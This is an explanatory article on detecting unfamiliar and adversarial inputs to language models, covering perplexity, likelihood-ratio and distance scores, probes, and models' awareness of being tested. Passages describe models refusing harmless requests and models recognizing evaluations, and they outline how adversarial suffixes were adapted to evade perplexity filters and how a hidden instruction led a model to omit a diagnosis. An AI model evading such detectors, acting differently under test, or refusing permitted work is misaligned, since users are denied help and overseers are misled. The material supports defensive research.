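# Whether language models can recognize adversarial or unfamiliar inputs

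## What counts as recognizing an input

A large language model is a program that continues text, which it learns to do from a very large body of writing. Before release, its developers usually add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain kinds of help. Most of what people type into it is ordinary, but a user may write in a way that the training data hardly covered, someone may disguise a forbidden request so that the model answers it, or a researcher may invent a situation, complete with emails and files, to see what the model does. Developers would like the model, or a detector running beside it, to notice such inputs. Accuracy matters to users too, because a system that mistakes unusual inputs for hostile ones refuses to help them. Anyone who uses a safety test to predict how a model will behave in real use also needs to know whether the model recognized that it was being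 tested.

"Recognize" covers three judgments here. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data that a model or detector learned from. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it. A text can be out-of-distribution, a jailbreak, or part of a test without being either of the others.

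### Unfamiliar, hostile or staged

A harmless question in a dialect that is rare in the training data is out-of-distribution but not adversarial. Language software has long handled such text poorly. *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (2022) describes part-of-speech taggers that were trained on mainstream American English and gave uninterpretable output on African American English. A safety filter with the same weakness flags harmless text as harmful. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that screen prompts for image generators, using the same prompts in several dialects. One filter wrongly flagged 15.58 percent of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.37 percent in African American English and 43.75 percent in Chicano English. Compared with standard American English, the rate was nearly the same for Indian English and about 7.5 points lower for Jamaican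 English, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the errors. Some dialects happen to share surface features with the text the filter learned to flag.

Conversely, a fluent jailbreak may be hostile but familiar, written in courteous, grammatical prose of a kind the model has processed millions of times. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) gives examples from content moderation that contain no suspicious vocabulary, such as a polite request to keep a conversation secret or a friendly offer of money.

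Not everyone separates adversarial inputs from unfamiliar ones. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) treats jailbreaks as essentially out-of-distribution inputs, on the grounds that attackers garble meaning or add special characters, which pushes the model away from its training data. That description fits some attacks much better than others. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, against twelve families of jailbreak on four models. The detector's threshold allowed it to flag about 5 percent of harmless prompts. On three of the models, it caught every prompt in one family that appends strange strings to a request, but averaged over all twelve families it caught between 12 and 25 percent.

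A detector that treats unfamiliar inputs as attacks will also flag unfamiliar inputs that are harmless. The 2025 paper *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* measured this problem in models that take both images and text. It tested JailDAM, a detector that learns only from harmless examples and flags whatever differs from them. In the original test, 95 percent of the inputs it flagged were attacks. When the researchers added harmless inputs from unfamiliar fields, including questions about medical images, that figure dropped to 57 percent. JailDAM still caught about as many attacks, but it also flagged harmless inputs from the new fields.

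Test inputs may or may not be adversarial or unfamiliar. A school arithmetic problem from a published benchmark is a familiar, harmless test, but a tester may also send a real jailbreak to see whether the model complies. A refusal alone does not show whether the model detected the hostile request, the test, or just odd phrasing.

### From signal to behavior

A model may also recognize an input without saying so or acting on it, in which case the recognition exists only as a signal in the numbers the model computes internally. In other cases, the model may behave differently or put the recognition into words, either in its answer or in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write first. When a model recognizes that it is being tested, researchers call this verbalized evaluation awareness if the model says so, and unverbalized evaluation awareness if it shows only in internal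 states or behavior.

These stages can be only weakly related in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared six models' internal signals of being tested with what the models wrote, prompt by prompt. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid an instruction in hospital discharge letters that led a model to reassure the reader and leave out the disease. A second model translated the first one's internal states into plain language, and an automated judge, which never saw the letters, read the translation and the final answer separately. With one version of the attack, the judge flagged 49 of 50 cases from the translation and 2 of 50 from the answer. One version of a different attack, a covert drug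 recommendation, left traces in only 7 of 50 translations. Even the high figure does not establish that the model knew of an attack. The judge recognized the manipulation from translations that described the reassuring tone imposed by the hidden instruction, which is what one would expect from a model that was simply obeying it.

A model can also identify a harm as wrong and still give guidance for it. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that models did both in 4 percent of cases about human trafficking and 79 percent of cases about surveillance. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), the model Minerva-7B received 124 pairs of requests, each with one risky request and one harmless control. It refused only the risky request in 22 pairs, complied with both in 59 and refused both in 43. In the last two groups, the replies alone don't show whether the model saw any difference between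 the requests. Some of the double refusals may be over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

Still, it is useful that a language model can at least write that something looks odd. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, which cannot do this. KataGo lost to strange play that amateurs can beat, and for most of the game it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent.

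### Reading a hidden state

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called the token's hidden state, which is a list of often several thousand numbers. Researchers often look for the internal signal in the hidden state of the prompt's last token, because at that point the model has processed the whole prompt but has not yet written anything.

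A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property, such as "this is a test", from hidden states. The plainest way to build one is to gather examples with the property and examples without it, average the hidden states of each group, and subtract:

v = (mean hidden state with the property) − (mean hidden state without it)

The vector v is a direction. To score a new input x, one projects its hidden state h(x) onto that direction:

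score(x) = h(x) · v / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. As *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) puts the idea, the further an input points along the direction, the more it exhibits the concept.

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries. Test prompts average (3, 1) and real-use prompts average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the probe's direction is the first axis. A new prompt at (2.6, 5) scores 2.6, which is closer to the test average of 3 than to the real-use average of 1. Its second entry is unusual, but it doesn't affect the score because both groups have the same average there. A probe for one property can therefore give a confident answer about an input unlike any used to build it.

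The meaning of a probe's direction depends on the examples used to build it. If every test prompt is a math problem and every real one is chat, the probe may learn to detect math. To guard against this, Heidari and colleagues built their direction from 16 matched pairs, each framing the same task once as coming from a user and once as an evaluation. They then applied it to prompts from benchmarks and from real conversations. These prompts still differed in topic, style and length, so the study controlled for such differences better when building the probe than when testing it.

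Many researchers instead train a probe by logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best separate the two groups. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found these probes about as accurate as those built from the difference of means, but the two methods find different directions. A trained probe may put weight on an entry unrelated to the property because that entry cancels noise in other entries. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) measured how much the trained weights vary with the data. It trained each of 150 probes five times on different portions of its examples and compared the resulting weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the least similar pair among each probe's five vectors, the median similarity was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other,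 compared with 0.99 for the difference of means. Either method can be used to sort inputs, but the difference of means is a safer guide to how the model represents a property.

A working probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model by adding a chosen vector to its hidden states as it runs, to strengthen or weaken a property. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) points out that a linear probe supplies such a vector, since researchers can add or subtract the direction it has learned. Heidari and colleagues steered four models toward the "test" side and had a judge model rate, from 0 to 3, how far each output expressed awareness of being tested. For the three models with a regular pattern, the average rating rose by about 0.2 to 1.5 points at the most responsive layer. The fourth,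 Qwen3-32B, returned empty answers at many settings. At the strongest setting, the added vector was as long as an average hidden state, which is a very large change. The result shows that the direction can change what a model writes, but leaves open how much it does so without steering.

### Thresholds and false alarms

A detector, such as a probe, gives each input a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags an input. Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate, which is the share of attacks the detector flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs it flags.

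AUROC avoids this choice. It is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It is useful for comparisons because it does not depend on how many positive and negative cases the test set contains. JailDAM's precision could have fallen just because the researchers added more harmless inputs, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.91 to 0.71, so the detector had become worse at telling positive cases from negative ones.

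A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. If every attack outscores exactly 94 percent of harmless prompts, the AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags only the top 5 percent of harmless prompts misses every attack, because the attacks all score just below it. Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar real case, in which a detector with an AUROC of 0.942 on one attack family caught 11 percent of those attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4 percent and all of them at 7.6 percent. On the same model, a linear probe with an average AUROC of 0.950 caught 70.5 percent of attacks at a target false-positive rate of 5 percent and 36.3 percent at a target of 1 percent.

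The same threshold may also produce a different false-alarm rate on real users' prompts than on the data used to set it. When the same researchers set one detector to flag 5 percent of a curated set of harmless instructions, it flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. The study used published attacks that nobody had adjusted to evade the detectors.

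Attacks are also rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and runs a detector that catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of other requests.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, under 1 percent, are correct. The detector is working normally, but there are so many harmless requests that the small share it flags by mistake outnumbers all the attacks. If 10,000 of the million requests were attacks, about 48 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct, and its AUROC would be unchanged. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces awareness of this problem in computer security to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on detecting network intrusions, and complains that the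 field still has no clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate must be. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, ask developers of fraud detectors to state the attack rate they assume whenever they report how often an intervention is justified.

In the example, half the flags would be right only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than 90 of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about one in 11,000. Few studies of jailbreak detection use enough harmless prompts to measure a rate that small; Tehabsim and colleagues tested their detector on 500 at a time. A weaker detector can still be useful for selecting which requests get a slower, more expensive check. Checking all 10,089 flagged requests this way may be affordable even if refusing the 9,999 harmless ones among them would be unacceptable.

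## Statistical scores for unfamiliar text

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Anyone with access to these probabilities can check how likely the actual next token was, which indicates how unusual the text is to the model at that point. Researchers combine the probabilities of the actual tokens into a score for the whole input. Other scores compare the probabilities from two models, or measure how far the text's hidden states are from those of ordinary text.

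### Perplexity

The most familiar of these scores is perplexity. For a text x made of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the formula is:

log perplexity(x) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is calculated from the text and a reference model, which may be the model being protected or a different one. It is 1 for text that the reference model predicts perfectly, and it has no upper limit. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens had a typical probability of 1 in 20. Using perplexity to detect attacks assumes that hostile text is improbable and ordinary text is not.

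Some invented probabilities for three four-token texts show when that assumption works:

| Text | Token probabilities | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 | 0.01 | 3.2 |
| Nonsense string | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.002, 0.0005 | 0.0000000000001 | 1,778 |
| Fluent attack | 0.3, 0.4, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.015 | 2.9 |

The nonsense string scores high because none of its tokens helps to predict the next. The fluent attack scores slightly lower than the ordinary request because each word follows naturally from the last, and the formula does not take into account what the text asks for.

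Perplexity filtering looked like a promising defense in 2023, because a new kind of jailbreak used a search program to find a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that stopped a model from refusing. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two perplexity filters against 20-token strings of this kind appended to harmful requests. One filter scored the whole prompt. The other split the prompt into windows of ten tokens and flagged it if any window scored too high.

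Measuring perplexity in short windows helps because ordinary text dilutes the nonsense. If the nonsense string in the table follows sixteen ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 3.2, all twenty tokens together have a perplexity of only about 11. A ten-token window containing the nonsense and six ordinary tokens has a perplexity of about 40.

Jain and colleagues set the thresholds for the whole-prompt and windowed filters at the highest score in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Both filters therefore let all of those requests through and were meant to detect only the string added by an attack. On five models, at most 1 percent of the attacks got past either filter. But the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3 percent of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9 percent on average and 16 percent on one model. Jain and colleagues judged it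 untenable to drop about one in ten harmless requests, and suggested sending high-scoring prompts to other defenses instead of refusing them.

Jain and colleagues also changed the search program to look for strings with low perplexity, but strings that were both probable and effective were hard to find. At the strongest setting before the attack stopped working, nearly all attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20 percent passed the windowed one. They therefore thought that text might be easier to defend than images, but warned that better search programs could change this. A year later, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reported that perplexity perfectly separated unadapted attacks from natural prompts, but that adapted attacks had much lower perplexity than natural prompts.

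Fluent attacks need no such adaptation, which helps explain why the perplexity detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested missed so many jailbreaks. False alarms also persist. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examines perplexity filters for retrieved emails, which may contain hostile instructions, and warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can naturally have high perplexity. Perplexity still takes little extra compute, since a model can calculate it while processing the prompt, and it remains a reasonable check for one kind of attack. For the same kind of attack, *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) replaces the fixed formula with a trained model that finds and removes the added string.

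### The ratio between two models

A text can also have a low probability simply because it is long. Its probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every token. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over tokens, and a second approach corrects for it by comparing the probabilities two models assign to the same text.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, started from a base model and a copy of it that had received further training, called fine-tuning, on a narrower collection. Their score is:

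S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A high ratio of a text's probability under the base model to its probability under the fine-tuned model suggests that the text is unlike the fine-tuning data. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on legal documents. A long contract might have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under the base model and 10⁻³⁰ under the fine-tuned one, for a ratio of 10⁻¹⁰. A short recipe might have probabilities of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻²², for a ratio of 100. The ratio correctly ranks the recipe as less familiar than the contract, whereas the fine-tuned model's probability alone would rank it as more familiar.

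Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they used online discussion posts from 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data and sentences from film reviews in SST-2 as the unfamiliar data. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the fine-tuned model's probability alone had an AUROC of 0.008, which means it ranked almost every film sentence as more familiar than almost every post. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. The short length of SST-2 sentences is a likely cause of the low score. When the unfamiliar data was IMDB, whose film reviews are much longer, the probability alone reached 0.755.

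The argument for using a ratio comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics. It shows that the best possible test compares p_out(x)/p_in(x) with a threshold, where p_out(x) is the probability of a text x among unfamiliar texts and p_in(x) is its probability among familiar ones. The fine-tuned model estimates p_in, but nobody knows p_out. Zhang and colleagues use the base model as a stand-in, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs will still be meaningful human language. Scoring by probability alone amounts to assuming that all possible strings, including random ones, are equally likely among unfamiliar texts.

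That assumption fits a cooking question sent to a law firm's chatbot better than it fits a nonsense attack. If both models assign the nonsense a similarly tiny probability, the ratio is close to 1 and may not stand out. Short questions are also difficult because they contain little text to score. For these, Zhang and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write an answer and scored the question and answer together, which worked better. For example, a model fine-tuned on mathematics answered a simple question about whether the United States has nuclear power plants by calculating a percentage of states.

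### Distance from ordinary text

Distance scores measure how far a text's embedding lies from the embeddings of familiar texts. An embedding is a vector that represents a text. It may be the average of a model's hidden states over all tokens, or the output of a separate model called an encoder. The assumption is that unfamiliar texts have embeddings far from those of familiar texts.

The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance. With z for the new embedding, μ for the mean of the familiar ones and Σ for their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction, it is:

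d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose familiar embeddings have two independent entries, both averaging 0, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. The points (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both a straight-line distance of 10 from the center. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 10, because a value of 10 is one standard deviation from the average in the first entry but ten in the second, where it is much more unusual.

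Statistical scores work very well for detecting text from clearly different domains. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) reports near-perfect detection using distances between a pretrained model's representations of texts, with better results than fine-tuned versions of the same model gave.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, apply distance to safety. Instead of listing kinds of harm, they model acceptable prompts and flag whatever departs from them. In a preliminary comparison of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944, against 0.733 for ordinary straight-line distance. Their full method, T3, looks at neighbors instead of a single center, and works as follows:

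1. Three encoders each turn a prompt into an embedding.
2. Around each safe reference prompt, T3 draws a ball just large enough to hold a fixed number of its nearest neighbors. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any ball, and how many balls contain it.
3. It then draws a ball around the new prompt, sized by that prompt's nearest neighbors among the other test prompts, and records whether any safe reference prompts fall inside and what share of them do.
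4. This gives four numbers per encoder, twelve in all. A statistical model that has learned only from safe prompts converts them into one anomaly score.

The about 40,000 safe prompts come from three collections of instructions for AI assistants. The table compares one version of T3 with PolyGuard, a filter trained on examples of harmful content. The false-positive rates are for a threshold that catches 95 percent of the harmful prompts.

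| Harmful test set | T3 AUROC | T3 false-positive rate | PolyGuard AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.783 |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% | 0.867 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% | 0.790 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% | 0.860 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.807 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% | 0.801 |

T3 separates most AdvBench requests from safe prompts, whereas Jain and colleagues' perplexity filters let these requests through by design because they are fluent. T3 can do this because embeddings also reflect what a text is about. The OffensEval result is harder to interpret because OffensEval consists of Twitter posts and the safe prompts are instructions, so a detector could do well by telling the two formats apart. On BeaverTails and XSTest, where harmful material is phrased much like ordinary requests, T3 is not far from guessing.

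Step 3 raises another doubt because the score depends partly on which other prompts are in the test. Similar harmful prompts tested together could have small balls that contain no safe prompts. The same prompt might get a different score on a live service, where most traffic is harmless.

### Averages that hide the evidence

T3 starts from one embedding per text. Many distance methods compute such an embedding by averaging over token embeddings, which can discard the feature that makes a text unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. Each familiar text has token embeddings near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each unfamiliar text has them near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

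AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a vector w and gives each token z a weight proportional to exp(β z·w), so tokens that point along w count for more. The number β controls how strongly the weights differ. The method does the same for all familiar texts together, projects both weighted averages onto w, and squares the difference:

d²(x) = (w · weighted average of x − w · weighted average of familiar texts)²

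With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the token (1, 1) in a familiar text gets about 98 percent of the weight, and the projection is 1.93. In an unfamiliar text, both tokens get half the weight, and the projection is 0. The squared difference from the familiar projection is about 3.7 for the unfamiliar text and 0 for the familiar one. The full method adds up these squared differences over many learned vectors. If β is 0, all weights are equal, and with enough vectors the result is the Mahalanobis distance again.

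Hofmann and colleagues tested the detector AP-OOD on a model that summarizes BBC news articles. Their unfamiliar inputs were other news articles, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. They set the threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar inputs and measured the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector also accepted. AP-OOD's miss rate averaged 4.67 percent, compared with 27.84 percent for the best earlier method. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which most resemble the BBC's, the miss rate fell from 74.20 to 12.88 percent.

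The gain was much smaller for a model that translates English into French. When the detectors scored the model's output, AP-OOD's average miss rate was 70.37 percent, compared with 77.08 percent for perplexity, so it still accepted most of the unfamiliar inputs. Perplexity did slightly better on translation than the older distance methods, although it had done badly on summaries. The researchers' explanation is that an article has many valid summaries, so a summary can be improbable without anything being wrong, whereas a sentence has fewer valid translations.

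### Is distance the right thing to measure?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas will not remove errors like these because they come from the whole approach. A large distance shows that an input has unusual features, and high uncertainty shows that the model does not clearly favor one of its labels. Neither establishes that the input came from a different source from the training data. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them, because its training did not require features that distinguish animals from aircraft.

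In one experiment, researchers trained a model to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. In other tests, the researchers estimated the best any method could do with the same features by training a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. On a hard set of images, that classifier still had more than 5 percent error with the largest model they tried. Using only the most useful features improved Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average, but the best features for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

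Uncertainty scores do no better in their tests. Classifiers are uncertain about photographs that contain several objects, even though such photographs are common in training data, because more than one label fits. Their experiment with text showed the opposite error, confidence about unfamiliar inputs. A language model had learned to judge, with 96.3 percent accuracy, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was usually just as confident about sentence pairs from two other datasets, and uncertainty scores missed more than 95 percent of one set and 92 percent of the other.

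Modeling the familiar data directly does not escape the problem. What one wants to know is the probability that x is out-of-distribution (OOD), which by Bayes' rule is:

p(OOD | x) = p(x | OOD) p(OOD) / p(x)

A model of familiar text does not estimate p(x | OOD), the probability of x among unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values flags anything far from 0 in either direction, including −2, where unfamiliar values almost never occur. Its AUROC is about 0.86. Flagging the largest values instead gives 0.92, and a badly wrong model of the familiar data, centered far to the left, produces the same ranking.

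Most of these experiments used image classifiers, and the argument applies to some text scores more than others. An embedding from a model trained on a wide range of text carries far more features than a three-label classifier, which helps explain the near-perfect results on distant topics. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining helps. The likelihood ratio has roughly the form that Bayes' rule requires, so the objection to it is the narrower one that the base model may poorly represent the inputs that actually arrive. But for inputs close to the familiar data, T3's results on BeaverTails and AP-OOD's on translation match what the critique predicts. These results also count against Ganguly and colleagues' claim that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution "by definition".

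### Unfamiliar compared with what?

All of these methods need a set of familiar data, which is hard to specify for a general-purpose model. Hofmann and colleagues define an input as out-of-distribution if its probability under the training distribution falls below a chosen cutoff. This definition is clear enough for a summarizer trained only on BBC articles. They note that for large language models, the training data are often secret and extremely broad, and training has several phases, so it is unclear which phase should define the distribution. For example, a post in a regional dialect may resemble thousands of web pages from the first phase but nothing in the later safety training.

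Choosing a narrower reference collection makes the detection problem well defined. Zhang and colleagues use the fine-tuning data, and Ganguly and colleagues use their 40,000 safe prompts. But the score then measures distance from that collection, and a model may handle a distant input well. Li and colleagues point out that users often want a model to cope with mild changes in its inputs instead of flagging them. In their image tests, training a model to be uncertain about outliers reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 percent.

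Another approach is to train the detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write outliers and trained classifiers with an extra category for them. This addresses the complaint that a classifier has no category for "something else". Li and colleagues had tried the same remedy on images, using real outliers, and found that it worked only when later outliers resembled the ones in training. For example, a model trained to label cups and skyscrapers as "other" also recognized bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice.

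Abbas and colleagues' results fit that pattern. When the familiar data were online comments or conversations about unethical behavior, their detectors missed none of the mathematics or programming problems, while standard confidence scores missed between 24 and 100 percent. But they trained a separate detector for each kind of outlier, so these results do not show how one detector would handle an unanticipated kind. When the familiar data were conversations about nonviolent unethical behavior, the detectors missed 56 percent of outlier conversations about sexual content, drugs and weapons, and 66 percent of those about discrimination and hate speech. Detectors trained on real examples of those harms still missed 22 and 51 percent.

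## Whether a model can tell that it lacks the knowledge a question needs

Likelihood and distance scores measure how unusual a text is, but users more often want to know whether the model has the knowledge to answer, which is a separate question. A model may easily answer a badly misspelled question about Paris but be unable to answer a plainly worded one about a small-town museum. Researchers have trained models to predict whether they can answer a question, and have also looked for signs that models already compute something like this prediction without such training.

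### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before writing one. The method had three steps:

1. A model answered each question in a trivia collection 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. The researchers turned the results into labels. If 20 of the 30 answers were correct, the question entered the training data 20 times as "I know" and 10 times as "I don't know".
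3. They gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict these labels from the end of the question.

On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated, meaning that it closely matched how often the model answered correctly. A calibrated model correctly answers about 70 percent of the questions to which it gives a P(IK) of 70 percent. AUROC doesn't measure calibration. A model that gave 10 percent to every question it always got right and 5 percent to every question it always got wrong would have a perfect AUROC of 1.0 but terrible calibration. The Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, reflects both calibration and the ranking that AUROC measures. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50 percent gives 0.25.

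The table compares training on trivia alone with training on the first four kinds of question. The math word problems were new to the predictor in both cases.

| Questions | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier | Four kinds: AUROC | Four kinds: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
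| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The predictor trained on trivia was even better at ranking arithmetic questions by whether the model could answer them than at ranking trivia questions, but its probabilities for arithmetic were poorly calibrated. On story completion, it gave low probabilities to everything and did worse than guessing 50 percent every time. Broader training improved the results for word problems but shifted the predictor from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

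P(IK) might also measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two equally large models with different training data. On questions that only the first model answered correctly, its average P(IK) was 0.463 and the second's was 0.409. On questions that only the second answered correctly, the first model's average was 0.408 and the second's was 0.477. Each model gave higher scores to the questions it answered correctly, but the differences were only 0.05 to 0.07, so general difficulty probably accounts for much of P(IK).

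P(IK) changed with information in the prompt, although the researchers had not trained the model for this. It was 18 percent for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78 percent when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

### Calibration on new kinds of question

Methods for estimating a model's confidence still don't transfer reliably to new subjects. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence probes worked reasonably well on new datasets from the same field, but not consistently across fields, such as from factual questions to mathematics. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to report their confidence before and after reasoning about math problems. The training also improved calibration on general trivia and difficult science questions, but the paper still describes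 calibration on unfamiliar data as challenging.

Models' ability to rank their answers by confidence may transfer more easily to unfamiliar questions. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found that models' confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well across model sizes and three question sets, including medical exam questions that the researchers expected to be scarce in training data. But a good ranking doesn't establish how high confidence must be to trust an answer.

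Models can be overconfident even on familiar kinds of question. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) found that most of 29 models were overconfident about simple facts. The best-calibrated confidence estimates took into account whether rephrasing a statement changed the result. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented models with the same answers either as their own or as the user's. On math word problems, models were up to 19.5 percent more confident when the answer appeared to be their own.

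In the transfer studies, "unfamiliar" mostly means unlike the questions used to train the confidence estimate. CALIBER's confidence training did not include trivia questions, but the underlying model had probably been trained on a lot of text about the facts needed to answer them. These studies therefore test new subjects and formats more than missing knowledge. Questions about obscure or invented names test missing knowledge more directly.

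### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked in language models' hidden states for signs that the models recognize a name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned collection. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept.

Researchers asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Across all four categories, some of the models' internal features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. The features that separated the two groups most clearly were in the middle layers. One unknown-name feature was active for the misspelled name "Michael Joordan"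 and for a nonexistent film, "20 Angry Men".

These features also affect behavior. When the researchers steered the smaller model toward the unknown-name feature, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Part of the effect comes through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. To answer a question about a player, the model has to retrieve facts from the hidden state at the player's name, and steering toward "unknown" reduced its attention to that position even for names it knew. The added vectors were very large, though, about twice the length of a typical hidden state. When the researchers asked the model directly whether it knew a name, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names.

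*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) suggests how mistakenly recognizing a name can lead a model to guess. The study traced features that influence answers in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features associated with being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them, which allows the model to answer. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, but named a seemingly random sport when the researchers strengthened the features for familiar names.

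The same mechanism can produce a confident false answer when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it answered that it had no reliable information. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features for known names and answers. This suppressed the refusal, so the model gave a plausible title from his field even though it could not correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model eventually declined to answer.

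This account is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had to use strong interventions. Activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

A model may invent an answer even when it has never seen the name in the question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) found that models often invented facts about made-up subjects. It proposes that for some kinds of fact, a model has learned a general pattern that easily supplies a plausible answer even without information about the subject. The finding may also apply to questions about real subjects, since *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behave much the same way on nonexistent concepts as on rare real ones.

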